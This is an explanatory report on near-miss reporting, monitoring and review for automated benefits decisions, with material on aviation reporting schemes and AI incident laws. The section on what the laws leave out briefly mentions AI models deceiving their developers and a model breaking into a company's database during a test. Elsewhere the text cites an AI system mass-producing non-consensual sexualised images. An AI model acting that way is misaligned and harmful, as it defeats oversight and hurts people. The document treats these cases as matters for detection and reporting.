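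| What stopped the error | Controls that had already failed | Near misses a year | Chance of harm at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form check | None | 100 | 2.5% |
| Tax comparison | Form check | 90 | 5% |
| Caseworkers' review | Form check and comparison | 5 | 50% |
| Clerk who knew the applicant | All three | Almost none | Almost 100% |

The chance that an error causes harm is the product of the shares of errors that the remaining controls miss. An error that has just reached the comparison has a 10% × 50% = 5% chance of causing harm. The true chances are higher if the controls tend to miss the same errors.

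Reviewers can also use near misses at the last control to estimate how much harm has gone unrecorded. If the caseworkers stop half of the errors that reach them, they miss about one for each one they catch, so five catches in the log suggest about five wrongful refusals, even if the incident record is empty. If they stop only a fifth, five catches suggest about 20. In general, the expected number of missed errors is the number of catches multiplied by (1 − *c*)/*c*, where *c* is the share of errors reaching the last control that it stops. With so few catches the estimate is rough, and the agency still has to measure *c* by testing.

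The agency can score a broken control the same way. Suppose the nightly comparison stops running for 73 days, a fifth of the year. About 40 hazardous cases arrive in that time, and the form check stops 20. The other 20 go straight to the caseworkers, who miss 10. With the comparison working, only about 1 person would have been wrongly refused, so the fault adds about 9 wrongful refusals. The agency should treat the fault as serious even if nobody complains.

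A score's accuracy depends on the figures used to calculate it. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often a diesel generator fails to start, but few organisations have measured how often their reviewers catch a mistake. An agency that knows only that its caseworkers stop between 30% and 70% of errors should score the near miss at 30% to 70%. Even this rough range clearly distinguishes the near miss from an error that the online form rejected.

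### Heinrich's ratio

Many safety managers have hoped they could simply predict the number of accidents from the number of near misses. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Later users often drew these proportions as a triangle and treated them as a law. On that view, halving near misses should halve serious injuries.

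Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because the original records no longer exist, as Fred Manuele, a safety engineer and one of his best-known critics, pointed out. Employers in the 1920s also had little reason to record accidents that hurt nobody, so it is unclear how anyone could have counted them.

Later data have produced ratios different from Heinrich's 10 no-injury accidents for every injury. *Maritime Near Miss Reporting* (Craig, 2015) describes a project with 29 industry partners that collected about 75,000 records of near misses and 14,000 of injuries, or about 5 to 1. Shipping may be more dangerous than the workplaces Heinrich studied, or crews may report a smaller share of their near misses, but the ratio alone is not enough to tell which.

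There is no reason to expect a fixed ratio of near misses to incidents, because that would require every organisation to have equally good controls. If near misses are the hazardous cases that controls stop, and incidents are the ones they fail to stop, the ratio is *e*/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of hazardous cases stopped. It is 99 to 1 if the controls stop 99% of hazardous cases, 9 to 1 if they stop 90%, and 1 to 1 if they stop half.

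Heinrich's critics also argue that minor and severe events often have different causes. Falls on stairs and cut fingers account for many injuries at an oil refinery, but they have little to do with the pressure and temperature failures that cause explosions. In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. Company managers had been aboard that day to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss work. The crew may have been very good at preventing falls, but their injury record was not evidence of whether the well was under control.

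The same thing can happen with automated decisions. Suppose half of the agency's 200 hazardous cases a year involve an extra zero in the income field, and the controls stop all of them. The other half involve missing forms, and the controls stop 55% of those. The agency then has 155 near misses and 45 wrongful refusals a year. If it redesigns the income field so that nobody can enter an extra zero, near misses fall by almost two-thirds, to 55, but wrongful refusals stay at 45.

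Heinrich's idea is more defensible for a single type of error with a single cause. He wrote of "similar" accidents, and if cases with missing forms keep arising in the same way and go through the same controls, fewer near misses of that type probably mean fewer wrongful refusals. The agency still has to work out the proportion of near misses to wrongful refusals from its own data. The nuclear regulator's method scores each event by what failed, so it can give a failed generator and a twisted ankle very different weights.

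### Why the number of near misses is hard to interpret

Suppose the agency's near-miss log has 40 entries one year and 80 the next. The agency may have received twice as many hazardous cases, or staff may have reported twice the share of the errors they caught. A fault in an early control could also have sent more errors to caseworkers, who log what they find, instead of to software that rejects errors without recording them. Apolitical argues that a rise may mean staff are noticing problems and speaking up. This is possible, but a manager could use the same argument to dismiss a real increase in danger.

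A fall in near misses can be just as misleading. In the example with three controls, suppose the nightly comparison deteriorates and stops 80% of errors instead of 90%. It now stops 80 hazardous cases a year and lets 20 through to the caseworkers, who stop 10 and miss 10. Total near misses fall from 195 to 190, while wrongful refusals double from 5 to 10. Near misses at the last control also double from 5 to 10, so the agency would see the change if it counted near misses separately for each control.

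In some studies, near misses appear to reflect danger. Safety+Health's *Risk-averse miners less prone to near misses* describes a survey of more than 1,300 miners at 20 mines. Each extra point of risk avoidance on a six-point scale was associated with a 34% lower probability of near misses. The researchers asked every miner how often they had experienced near misses in the past six months and checked the answers against company reports. The result therefore depends less on who was willing to file a report, although cautious miners may remember or describe events differently.

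Results differ in studies that rely on what staff choose to report. In 1996, Amy Edmondson published a study of drug errors in eight hospital nursing teams. She had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had higher recorded rates. She attributed this to nurses in those teams being more willing to discuss their mistakes. Eight teams are too few to be conclusive, but the result shows that ranking teams by recorded errors could put the best ones last.

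Howell and colleagues (2015) studied about 5.9 million incident reports from English hospitals, most of which described events without harm. They found no association between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate, which means that neither a high nor a low reporting rate is enough to identify a safe hospital. The study does not prove that reporting is useless, because many patients die however good their care is, which makes deaths a crude measure of safety.

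An agency can better understand a rise in its own near misses by comparing the log with evidence that does not depend on people choosing to report. The table shows what the agency should expect to find if only one thing has changed.

| Evidence | If more hazardous cases arrived | If an early control got worse | If staff reported more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches that software logs automatically at the early control | More | Fewer | No change |
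| Share of caught seeded cases that staff log | No change | No change | Higher |
| Share of seeded cases that the early control stops | No change | Lower | No change |
| Wrongful refusals found by blind re-decision | More | More | No change |

Suppose caseworkers catch 50 seeded cases each year, and log 10 of them in the first year and 20 in the second. Chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large. If the software's automatic counts are also steady, better reporting probably explains most of the rise from 40 near misses to 80. If staff log the same share of seeded cases in both years but the comparison catches fewer errors than before, the agency should look for a fault in the comparison.

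## Getting near misses and anomalies reported

An agency needs both automatic logs and staff reports to find out about near misses. Software can log odd income figures that a busy caseworker would not report, but an automatic log will never show that a clerk recognised a name on an envelope. The agency will find out about events like that only if someone chooses to report them.

### What to log

A log should let someone who was not there reconstruct a decision from start to finish. Sidhu and colleagues call this property traceability. They want monitoring data to cover the sequence of inputs, outputs, system states and interactions that led to an incident, so that an outsider can verify what happened. For each of its 200,000 decisions a year, the benefits agency would need at least these items:

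| Item | What the agency records | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The application as submitted, every later correction, and the tax data used | Nobody can tell where an extra zero came from |
| Model and rule version | The exact software, benefit rules and settings in force | A re-run may use different rules and give a different answer |
| Output | The recommended award or refusal, and the rules that produced it | Investigators have only the final letter |
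| Confidence | The system's score for how sure it is, if it produces one | Nobody can check whether low scores predict errors |
| Human action | Who reviewed the case, when, what was on their screen, what they changed and why | A one-click approval is indistinguishable from a careful review |
| Final outcome | The letter, the payments, and the result of any appeal | Nobody links an error found on appeal to the original decision |

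Corrections should add an entry to the log and never replace one. If a caseworker corrects an income of $20,000 to $2,000 by overwriting it, the application is right but the only record of the near miss is gone.

The final outcome is usually the hardest item to record, because it arrives months later and is often kept in another department's files. A shared case number solves most of this problem. The agency also needs to compare the model's confidence scores with outcomes, because that is the only way to discover that, for example, answers scored at 95% are right only 80% of the time.

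The agency can test the log by picking a few old decisions each month and trying to reproduce them. If the result differs, either the log is missing something or the software does not always give the same answer to the same input, as is common with language models. The agency should also compare the number of log entries with a count from another source, such as letters posted. This guards against the kind of failure Anthropic had, in which one setting switched off both a filter and its logging.

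Technical data alone may not explain a decision. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping records of design changes, safeguards and approvals. They acknowledge that full traceability conflicts with privacy, since a detailed log of benefit claims puts the people in it at risk. They also acknowledge that researchers have recovered sensitive details from supposedly anonymous data. The agency should restrict access and set a deletion date, but that date must be well after the last appeal.

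### Signals worth flagging

Nobody can read 200,000 log entries, so the software has to pick out the ones most likely to reveal a problem. Six signals are easy to collect, but each can have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff override | A caseworker turns a recommended refusal into an award | The caseworker had a document that the software lacked |
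| Fallback | The tax data service fails, so the system uses last year's income | The applicant's income has not changed |
| Input outside the expected range | An applicant for income support reports $24,000 a month | She received a redundancy payment |
| Conflicting rules | One rule grants a supplement and another removes it | The law contains a rare exception |
| Reversal on appeal | A panel restores a refused benefit | The applicant supplied new evidence |
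| Repeat complaints | An applicant calls a third time about the same deduction | The deduction is right but the letter is confusing |

A flagged decision is an anomaly until someone reviews it. A flag for an out-of-range income can come in time to hold back a refusal letter, while a reversal on appeal shows that an incident has already happened.

Flags that look minor one at a time can add up to a serious fault. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI incidents through rules for deciding which ones need wider attention. Rules that judge each event separately tended to miss harm that accumulates. In one case, an AI system produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak, but each image might rate only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale. Gomez and colleagues recommend grouping events that share a cause, as the EU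 already requires of banks and other financial firms when their computer systems fail.

Gomez and colleagues also propose borrowing a method from banks, where staff act on fraud when losses rise above an agreed tolerance. Suppose the agency's caseworkers normally override 30 decisions a week, and in the week after a software update they override 60. The number would almost never double by chance, so the agency should investigate the update even if every override looks reasonable. The agency should also investigate a drop from 30 to 5, because staff may have stopped checking.

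### Failures that leave no signal

An error produces no flag if the input looks ordinary, the software runs normally, the caseworker agrees with the result and the applicant does not complain. An income of $2,100 entered as $2,700 is still in the expected range. If a form about a dependent child is missing, there may be no entry to check against other records.

Most of these checks also miss a wrong rule that is applied consistently. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's incomes as its designers intended, so a search for software faults would have found none. Comparing two data sources similarly misses a mistake that both contain.

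An applicant who gives up halfway through a confusing online form loses her benefit just as someone who is refused does, but a log of decisions does not include her. The agency could log abandoned forms and telephone a few of the people who started them. Wrongful awards also tend to go unreported, because people who receive too much money have little reason to complain.

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that when harm is spread thinly, detection may depend entirely on reports from the people affected. An unflagged decision is therefore only slightly more likely to be right than any other decision, so the agency has to check some unflagged decisions too.

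### How to review 4,000 flags

If the software flags 2% of 200,000 decisions a year, the agency has 4,000 flags to review. At 15 minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, more than half a year's work for one person. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large volumes of alerts lead to fatigue. Reviewers who rush through 4,000 flags may miss more than they would by examining 700 carefully.

The agency can start by separating the flags where severe harm could have happened, whether or not any harm occurred. One workable rule is to call a flag potentially severe if a mistake would cut off someone's entire income or if the same fault could affect many people. If 400 flags meet this test, staff review all of them, plus 300 chosen at random from the other 3,600. These 700 reviews take 175 hours.

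Suppose the reviewers find 40 hazardous cases among the 400 potentially severe flags and 6 more in the sample of 300 less severe flags. The agency sampled only one in 12 of the less severe flags, so each case found there represents about 12, and the estimate for that group is 72. The agency should therefore report an estimated total of 112, rather than the 46 cases the reviewers found.

The 40 is a full count, but the 72 is uncertain. With 6 cases in 300, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or from 27 to 155 cases among the 3,600 flags, so the total could be from 67 to 195. Reviewing 1,200 of the less severe flags instead of 300 would take another 225 hours. If the rate stayed the same, this would narrow the range for that group to roughly 46 to 107.

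The sample also tests the rule for sorting flags. If one of the 6 cases threatened someone's entire income, there may be about a dozen such cases among the 3,600, and the agency should widen its definition of "potentially severe".

A sample of one in 12 flags will usually catch a common fault but can easily miss a rare one. If one fault caused 36 of the 3,600 flags, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If the fault caused only 10, the chance is about 58%. The agency can improve these chances by sampling each type of signal separately. If only 60 flags involve conflicting rules, it could review all 60 and give them less weight in the total.

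These results apply only if reviewers choose the files at random. If they pick the shortest files, or the first 300 of the year, they can't generalize the results to the rest.

The sample also provides no direct evidence about the 196,000 decisions without flags. If about 200 hazardous cases arrive each year and 112 of them raise a flag, the other 88 are among those decisions, or about 1 in 2,200. A small random sample would not reliably include cases this rare, so the agency should use seeded cases and count how many raise a flag.

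### The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

People can report some of the problems that automatic flags miss. The best-known scheme for collecting such reports was set up after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport on 1 December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

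The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA pays for the system, but it is run by the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists four design principles: reporting is voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent of the regulator. Anyone, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, can report an event, even if it did no harm.

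The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the system keeps reporters' identities secret. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA date-stamps and returns without keeping a copy. NASA then removes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports, and federal rules bar it from using them to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

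The returned strip is also the reporter's proof of having filed, which can be valuable. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows the pilot is unqualified or incompetent
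- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. NASA leaves the names in these reports, so someone who reports an accident to ASRS by mistake gets neither confidentiality nor immunity.

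NASA says the scheme has received more than 2.3 million reports since it began in April 1976. It usually receives over 10,000 a month, though in February 2026 it received 8,846. Analysts read every report, and that month they sent 36 safety alerts to organisations that could fix a problem. Thirteen of the alerts were about airports. NASA says the scheme contributed to several reforms, including the rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of flight, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

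### Why voluntary reports cannot be counted as a rate

Some people who see something go wrong are more likely than others to file a voluntary report. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association notes in *NASA ASRS Reports* that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver of penalties. Someone who has strayed into restricted airspace therefore has a stronger motive to report than someone who noticed a confusing runway sign and broke no rule. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, so it gives people who commit them no reason to report.

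Incentives may strongly affect who reports. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 53% of the February reports, while air traffic controllers filed 3%. The FAA's penalty waiver does not cover controllers because they have a separate reporting programme with its own terms, and they probably send many of their reports there. Their small share therefore does not necessarily mean that they see fewer hazards.

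Searching the public database does not solve the problem. The FAA's *Business Rules* for the data note that fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter it. The database is a good source of examples, but its totals depend on who chose to report and which reports NASA chose to add.

Even the people who run a voluntary reporting scheme can struggle to explain a change in the number of reports it receives. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs one for charter operators, and AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, reports that submissions fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that winter weather had raised the earlier figures, that safety had improved, or that employees were taking part less. AIN considered the last explanation more likely because other schemes were still receiving many reports. The foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called the year's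 decline an encouraging sign of effective safety measures, but also promised a check for "Reporting Fatigue" in 2026.

Reporting can be close to complete when many people see the same kind of event and have somewhere to report it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Most of those reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% filed by others. These collisions are hard to miss and embarrass nobody, so the agency should not expect to hear about 91% of its wrongful refusals. But it could also use several channels, taking reports from call centres, appeal panels and charities that advise applicants.

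### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems by purpose, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards. They intended the study to guide the design of incident reporting for general-purpose AI, but much of it also applies to a benefits system.

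Wei and Heim's central finding is that few systems manage to pursue both learning and accountability. Learning requires people to volunteer what went wrong, and they are less likely to do so when being held accountable could mean a fine. Wei and Heim suggest that governments that want both may need separate systems. Compulsory reports that can lead to penalties usually go to regulators, and reports meant for learning usually go to agencies without enforcement powers.

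A reporting scheme needs more than an independent operator to work. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railways, modelled on ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute part of the success of ASRS to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early. They doubt that AI developers would be as willing to take part, because developers compete fiercely and already share little about their models. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

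Clear rules about what to report also matter. When US car safety rules were vague about which documents manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that defects existed or gave regulators misleading answers. Several states once exempted companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

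Duplicate reporting rules make the data hard to combine and give staff a reason to report as little as they can. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

Wei and Heim chose industries with established systems and did not weigh costs against benefits. Their study is therefore a good guide to the choices a designer faces and the ways a scheme can fail, but it cannot show how much harm any of these schemes prevented.

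### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

Supporters of mandatory reporting can point to the railways, where almost every company declined to take part when reporting was voluntary. By contrast, one analysis cited by Wei and Heim estimated that manufacturers, who must report by law, submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's main safety database. A duty to report may also change behaviour. Another study they cite found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, perhaps because companies took more care.

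A duty to report works best for events that are severe and hard to dispute. It is much harder to enforce for near misses, because an inspector can seldom prove that a clerk noticed something and kept quiet. If the threshold is low, reports of little value may also overwhelm the authority that receives them. Some researchers still want the duty to cover near misses. Sidhu and colleagues describe one such proposal, by Dixon and Frase, and note the argument that harms which seem insignificant one at a time can be severe in total.

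Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, prefers the aviation approach for AI near misses. He argues that databases built from media reports record harm only after it has happened, and that developers and users of AI should have incentives to share how they prevented harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, recommends reporting harm that occurs after deployment because even perfect safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome. It adds that existing regulators could deal with many of the problems this reporting uncovers without new powers over AI.

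Mandatory and voluntary reporting can coexist, as they do in aviation, where airlines must report certain accidents and their crews may report everything else. For an agency, automatic logging removes part of the dispute, because a flag for an out-of-range income does not depend on anyone's courage or goodwill. Voluntary reports then need to cover only what software cannot detect, as in the example of the clerk and the envelope.

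### Does protection shield wrongdoing?

Critics object that a promise not to punish lets people escape responsibility. A pilot who files a report on the ninth day after a mistake keeps their licence, while an equally safe pilot who files on the eleventh day after the same mistake may have it suspended. If a benefits agency promised caseworkers immunity, one who cleared flags without opening them might confess before an audit and keep their job.

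The conditions on the aviation waiver address much of this. They exclude deliberate violations and incompetence, and the five-year rule stops anyone from using the waiver repeatedly to escape penalties. The protection covers what the reporter wrote, but the FAA may still investigate the event using other evidence, such as radar data.

The objection is much stronger when a company asks for protection. A pilot gains nothing from a near collision and could die in it, but a company may save money when its software underpays people. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. If a company could keep an embarrassing document from the courts by filing it as a near-miss report, it would have a strong incentive to file as many as possible. Without any protection, though, companies that fear lawsuits may write less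 down. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report if lawyers could not obtain the reports, though people do not always do what they say they will in surveys.

The best compromise is to protect the reporter and the report, but not the organisation or its decision log. A caseworker who reports an honest mistake should not face discipline for it. The applicant should still get the money she is owed, and a court should still be able to see the inputs, the output and the reviewer's name. Protection should also exclude cases of actual harm, as it excludes accidents in aviation.

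### What the law requires

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems, which include many automated decision systems, to be able to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them, must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so an agency could comply without recording all the items in the table above. Six months is also short, given that Anthropic found the January 2026 break-in about seven months after it happened and Michigan's agency took almost two years to stop its automated fraud findings.

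These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they were due to start in August 2026. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, these systems include software for employment and access to essential services, and the duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some systems already on the market will also qualify for a grace period.

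*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because it lies outside the postponed chapters. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so the duty probably has little practical effect until they apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) predates the postponement and gives August 2026 as the starting date. Reports on some systems will go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus put the office in sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model by that model's provider, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines.

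The American laws cover a much smaller group, the developers of the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
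| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

An agency that buys software to decide benefit claims has no duty to report under either American law. In Europe, the main duty to report will fall on the software's supplier, which may depend on the agency to tell it when something goes wrong.

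### Near misses that the laws leave out

Almost every near miss falls outside these laws because their definitions of an incident generally require harm. Gomez and colleagues see a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights, which can count as serious incidents even without physical or financial damage.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not count some alarming events as critical safety incidents. The theft of a powerful model's weights does not count by itself if nobody is hurt. A model breaking into a real company's database during a test does not count by itself either, unless death, injury or catastrophic harm follows. The only category that does not require harm covers models that deceive their developers.

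Gomez and colleagues argue that waiting for harm is particularly unwise when the developer will never see it. If a model gives a user real help with a biological weapon, the developer's logs contain the conversation but not what the user does next. They recommend a short list of events that developers must report immediately, modeled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. This is a sound idea for the most serious dangers, but such a list would exclude a benefits agency's ordinary near misses, and a regulator would have little use for them.

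Official schemes for sharing near misses are rare. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, advises organisations to track and document incidents and errors but does not provide a shared channel for near misses. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues reported finding no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting risk incidents and sharing near misses.

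### A reporting channel inside the agency

Until such schemes exist, an agency has to build its own. ASRS suggests having someone outside the chain of command, such as an internal auditor, run it and remove names before managers read the reports. In a small office, colleagues may still guess who wrote a report, so the agency should promise confidentiality rather than anonymity. It should also publish the limits of its protection in advance, including that it does not cover deliberate misconduct.

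The form should be short enough to fill in between cases. Sidhu and colleagues recommend initially asking only for what a reporter can reasonably know and letting them mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. Each report gets a number so that staff can add details later. For a near miss, the form should also have a field for what stopped the harm. A clerk could write, "I recognised the name. Nothing else would have stopped the letter."

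People also need to see that their reports lead to changes. If nothing changes for several months, they will probably stop reporting. The agency could send staff a page each month describing two or three near misses and what it changed as a result. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter built around extracts from reports, which gets about 1.5 million reads a year.

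## Reviewing a near miss step by step

When a near-miss report arrives, the agency knows that an error almost caused harm, but it usually doesn't know how the error arose or whether the same fault has already harmed someone else. It can find out both through an eight-step review. One invented case illustrates each step.

In March, the benefits agency starts accepting employers' annual pay statements as proof of income. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with software tools, reads each statement and fills in the applicant's monthly income. One applicant earns $21,600 a year, or $1,800 a month. The agent enters $21,600 as her monthly income, so the system marks her valid claim for refusal. The form check, the nightly comparison with tax data and a caseworker's review all miss the error. On 31 July, a clerk posting the letters recognises her name, knows that she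 works part-time in a bakery, and holds the letter back.

### Two models from chemical plants

Chemical companies developed staged reviews of near misses long before anyone applied them to software. *Near-Miss Incident Management in the Chemical Process Industry* (Phimister, Oktem and colleagues, 2003) presents a seven-stage framework based on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites. A site can use the framework to find its weakest stage, which matters because a near miss that drops out at an early stage never reaches the later stages.

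The Dutch researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf had designed a near-miss system with seven modules about a decade earlier. Its users code the causes of many small events in a database and look for patterns before managers choose a remedy, so that managers don't redesign the plant after every odd event. They also record how people recovered from an error, which accident investigations often neglect because the recovery failed.

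| Step in the agency's review | Reason for the step | Phimister and colleagues | Van der Schaaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the logs | Systems delete or overwrite evidence | None | None |
| 2. Reconstruct the event | Memories and summaries leave things out | Causal analysis | Description |
| 3. Establish what stopped it | Luck may not recur | Causal analysis | Classification |
| 4. Rank it | Nobody can investigate everything | Prioritisation and distribution | Selection |
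| 5. Search past decisions | The fault may already have done harm | None | None |
| 6. Find the causes | A fix aimed at the wrong cause will fail | Causal analysis | Classification and computation |
| 7. Fix and test | A plausible fix may not work | Solution identification | Interpretation |
| 8. Close and share | Staff forget unfinished actions, and others may have the same fault | Dissemination and resolution | Evaluation |

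The match is approximate. Both models also begin earlier, with noticing the event, and Phimister and colleagues add a stage for reporting it.

Neither model has a separate step for searching past cases. A chemical plant can't usually go back and inspect every valve an operator opened last year, but an agency with good logs can re-examine every decision its software has made. For automated decisions, searching past cases is probably the most valuable step in the review.

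### Preserve the logs

The reviewer should first suspend automatic deletion and copy everything connected with the case, including the pay statement, the agent's inputs and outputs, the software versions, the caseworker's actions and the unsent letter. The agency should then correct the applicant's claim the same day, as a new entry, so that she does not have to wait for the review.

Without the original draft, a reviewer can miss an error that was corrected before the document was finished. Apolitical gives the example of Axon's Draft One, which drafts police reports from body-camera audio. Police forces can set it to keep the original AI draft so that a reviewer can compare it with the report the officer filed.

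A supplier may hold some of the evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved customers arrange for no storage. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation begins. If the agency's supplier keeps logs for 30 days, a request on 31 July will recover only July's logs, although the fault began in March. If the agency has chosen no storage to protect applicants' privacy, it will need to keep its own copies or accept that some reviews will fail.

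### Reconstruct the event

The reviewer next builds a timeline that gives the source for each entry and what each person could see at that moment. In the agency's case, it shows why three controls failed:

- The form check examines only figures that applicants type, so it never saw a figure that the agent had read from a document.
- The nightly comparison set the agent's figure against the applicant's annual income in the tax data without converting either one. Both were $21,600, so it reported a perfect match.
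- The caseworker saw a green mark beside the income, meaning that it agreed with the tax data, and confirmed the refusal.

Anyone who knows the answer will find it hard to believe that the caseworker missed it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had learned how a historical event ended thought that ending had been more predictable than people who had not. A reviewer can reduce the bias by reconstructing the caseworker's screen and asking other caseworkers to decide the same file, mixed in with ordinary ones. If most of them also confirm the refusal, the green mark is a bigger problem than the caseworker's carelessness.

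Knowing how much harm followed also distorts judgement. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge care in cases that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points. Reviewers of a near miss may instead be too lenient, as participants were in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

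### Establish what stopped it

For each control, the reviewer records whether the case reached it, whether it worked, and what would have happened next if it had failed. Here all three controls failed, and the next event would have been a refusal.

The clerk had no duty to check incomes, so the agency can't count her as a control. Asking clerks to look out for names they know would be a mistake, because they know very few of the applicants and the agency probably doesn't want staff acting on personal acquaintance.

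Apolitical adds a question about whether the person who found the problem felt able to report it. If the clerk says she had held back letters before and told nobody, the agency has learned something about its reporting channel as well as its software.

### Rank it by what could have happened

An agency that ranks events by actual harm would put this one at the bottom, because the applicant lost nothing. Airlines use methods that avoid this mistake. ARMS (Aviation Risk Management Solutions), a working group of airline safety specialists, published one in 2010. It asks two questions about an event:

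1. If the event had become an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been?
2. How effective were the remaining controls between the event and that outcome?

The second question covers only the controls that had not already failed. ARMS calls these remaining controls "not effective" if only luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident. The reviewer uses the answers to look up a score in a grid, shown here with rough equivalents for the benefits agency.

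| Most credible accident outcome | Equivalent at the agency | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the aircraft or several deaths | Many people lose their benefits | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| One or two deaths, or major damage | One person loses her benefits | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | A small or brief loss | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
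| No accident possible | No harm possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under ARMS, the letter that the clerk kept back scores 500. An extra zero that the online form rejects scores only 10, because two good controls could still have caught it. Suppose the agency also underpaid someone by $30 and corrected it a week later. The underpayment would score 100. Ranking by actual harm would put the underpayment first and rank the other two events equally.

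Reviewers should score the most credible outcome, not the worst imaginable one. Someone who loses her benefits could conceivably die as a result, but a reviewer who always assumed so would give every refusal the same score. Two reviewers may still disagree, so the agency should have them score some events separately and discuss the differences. The scores are an index based on expert judgement, whereas the nuclear regulator's precursor scoring produces probabilities. The index is quicker to produce, because a reviewer can answer the two questions in minutes without a model of the whole system.

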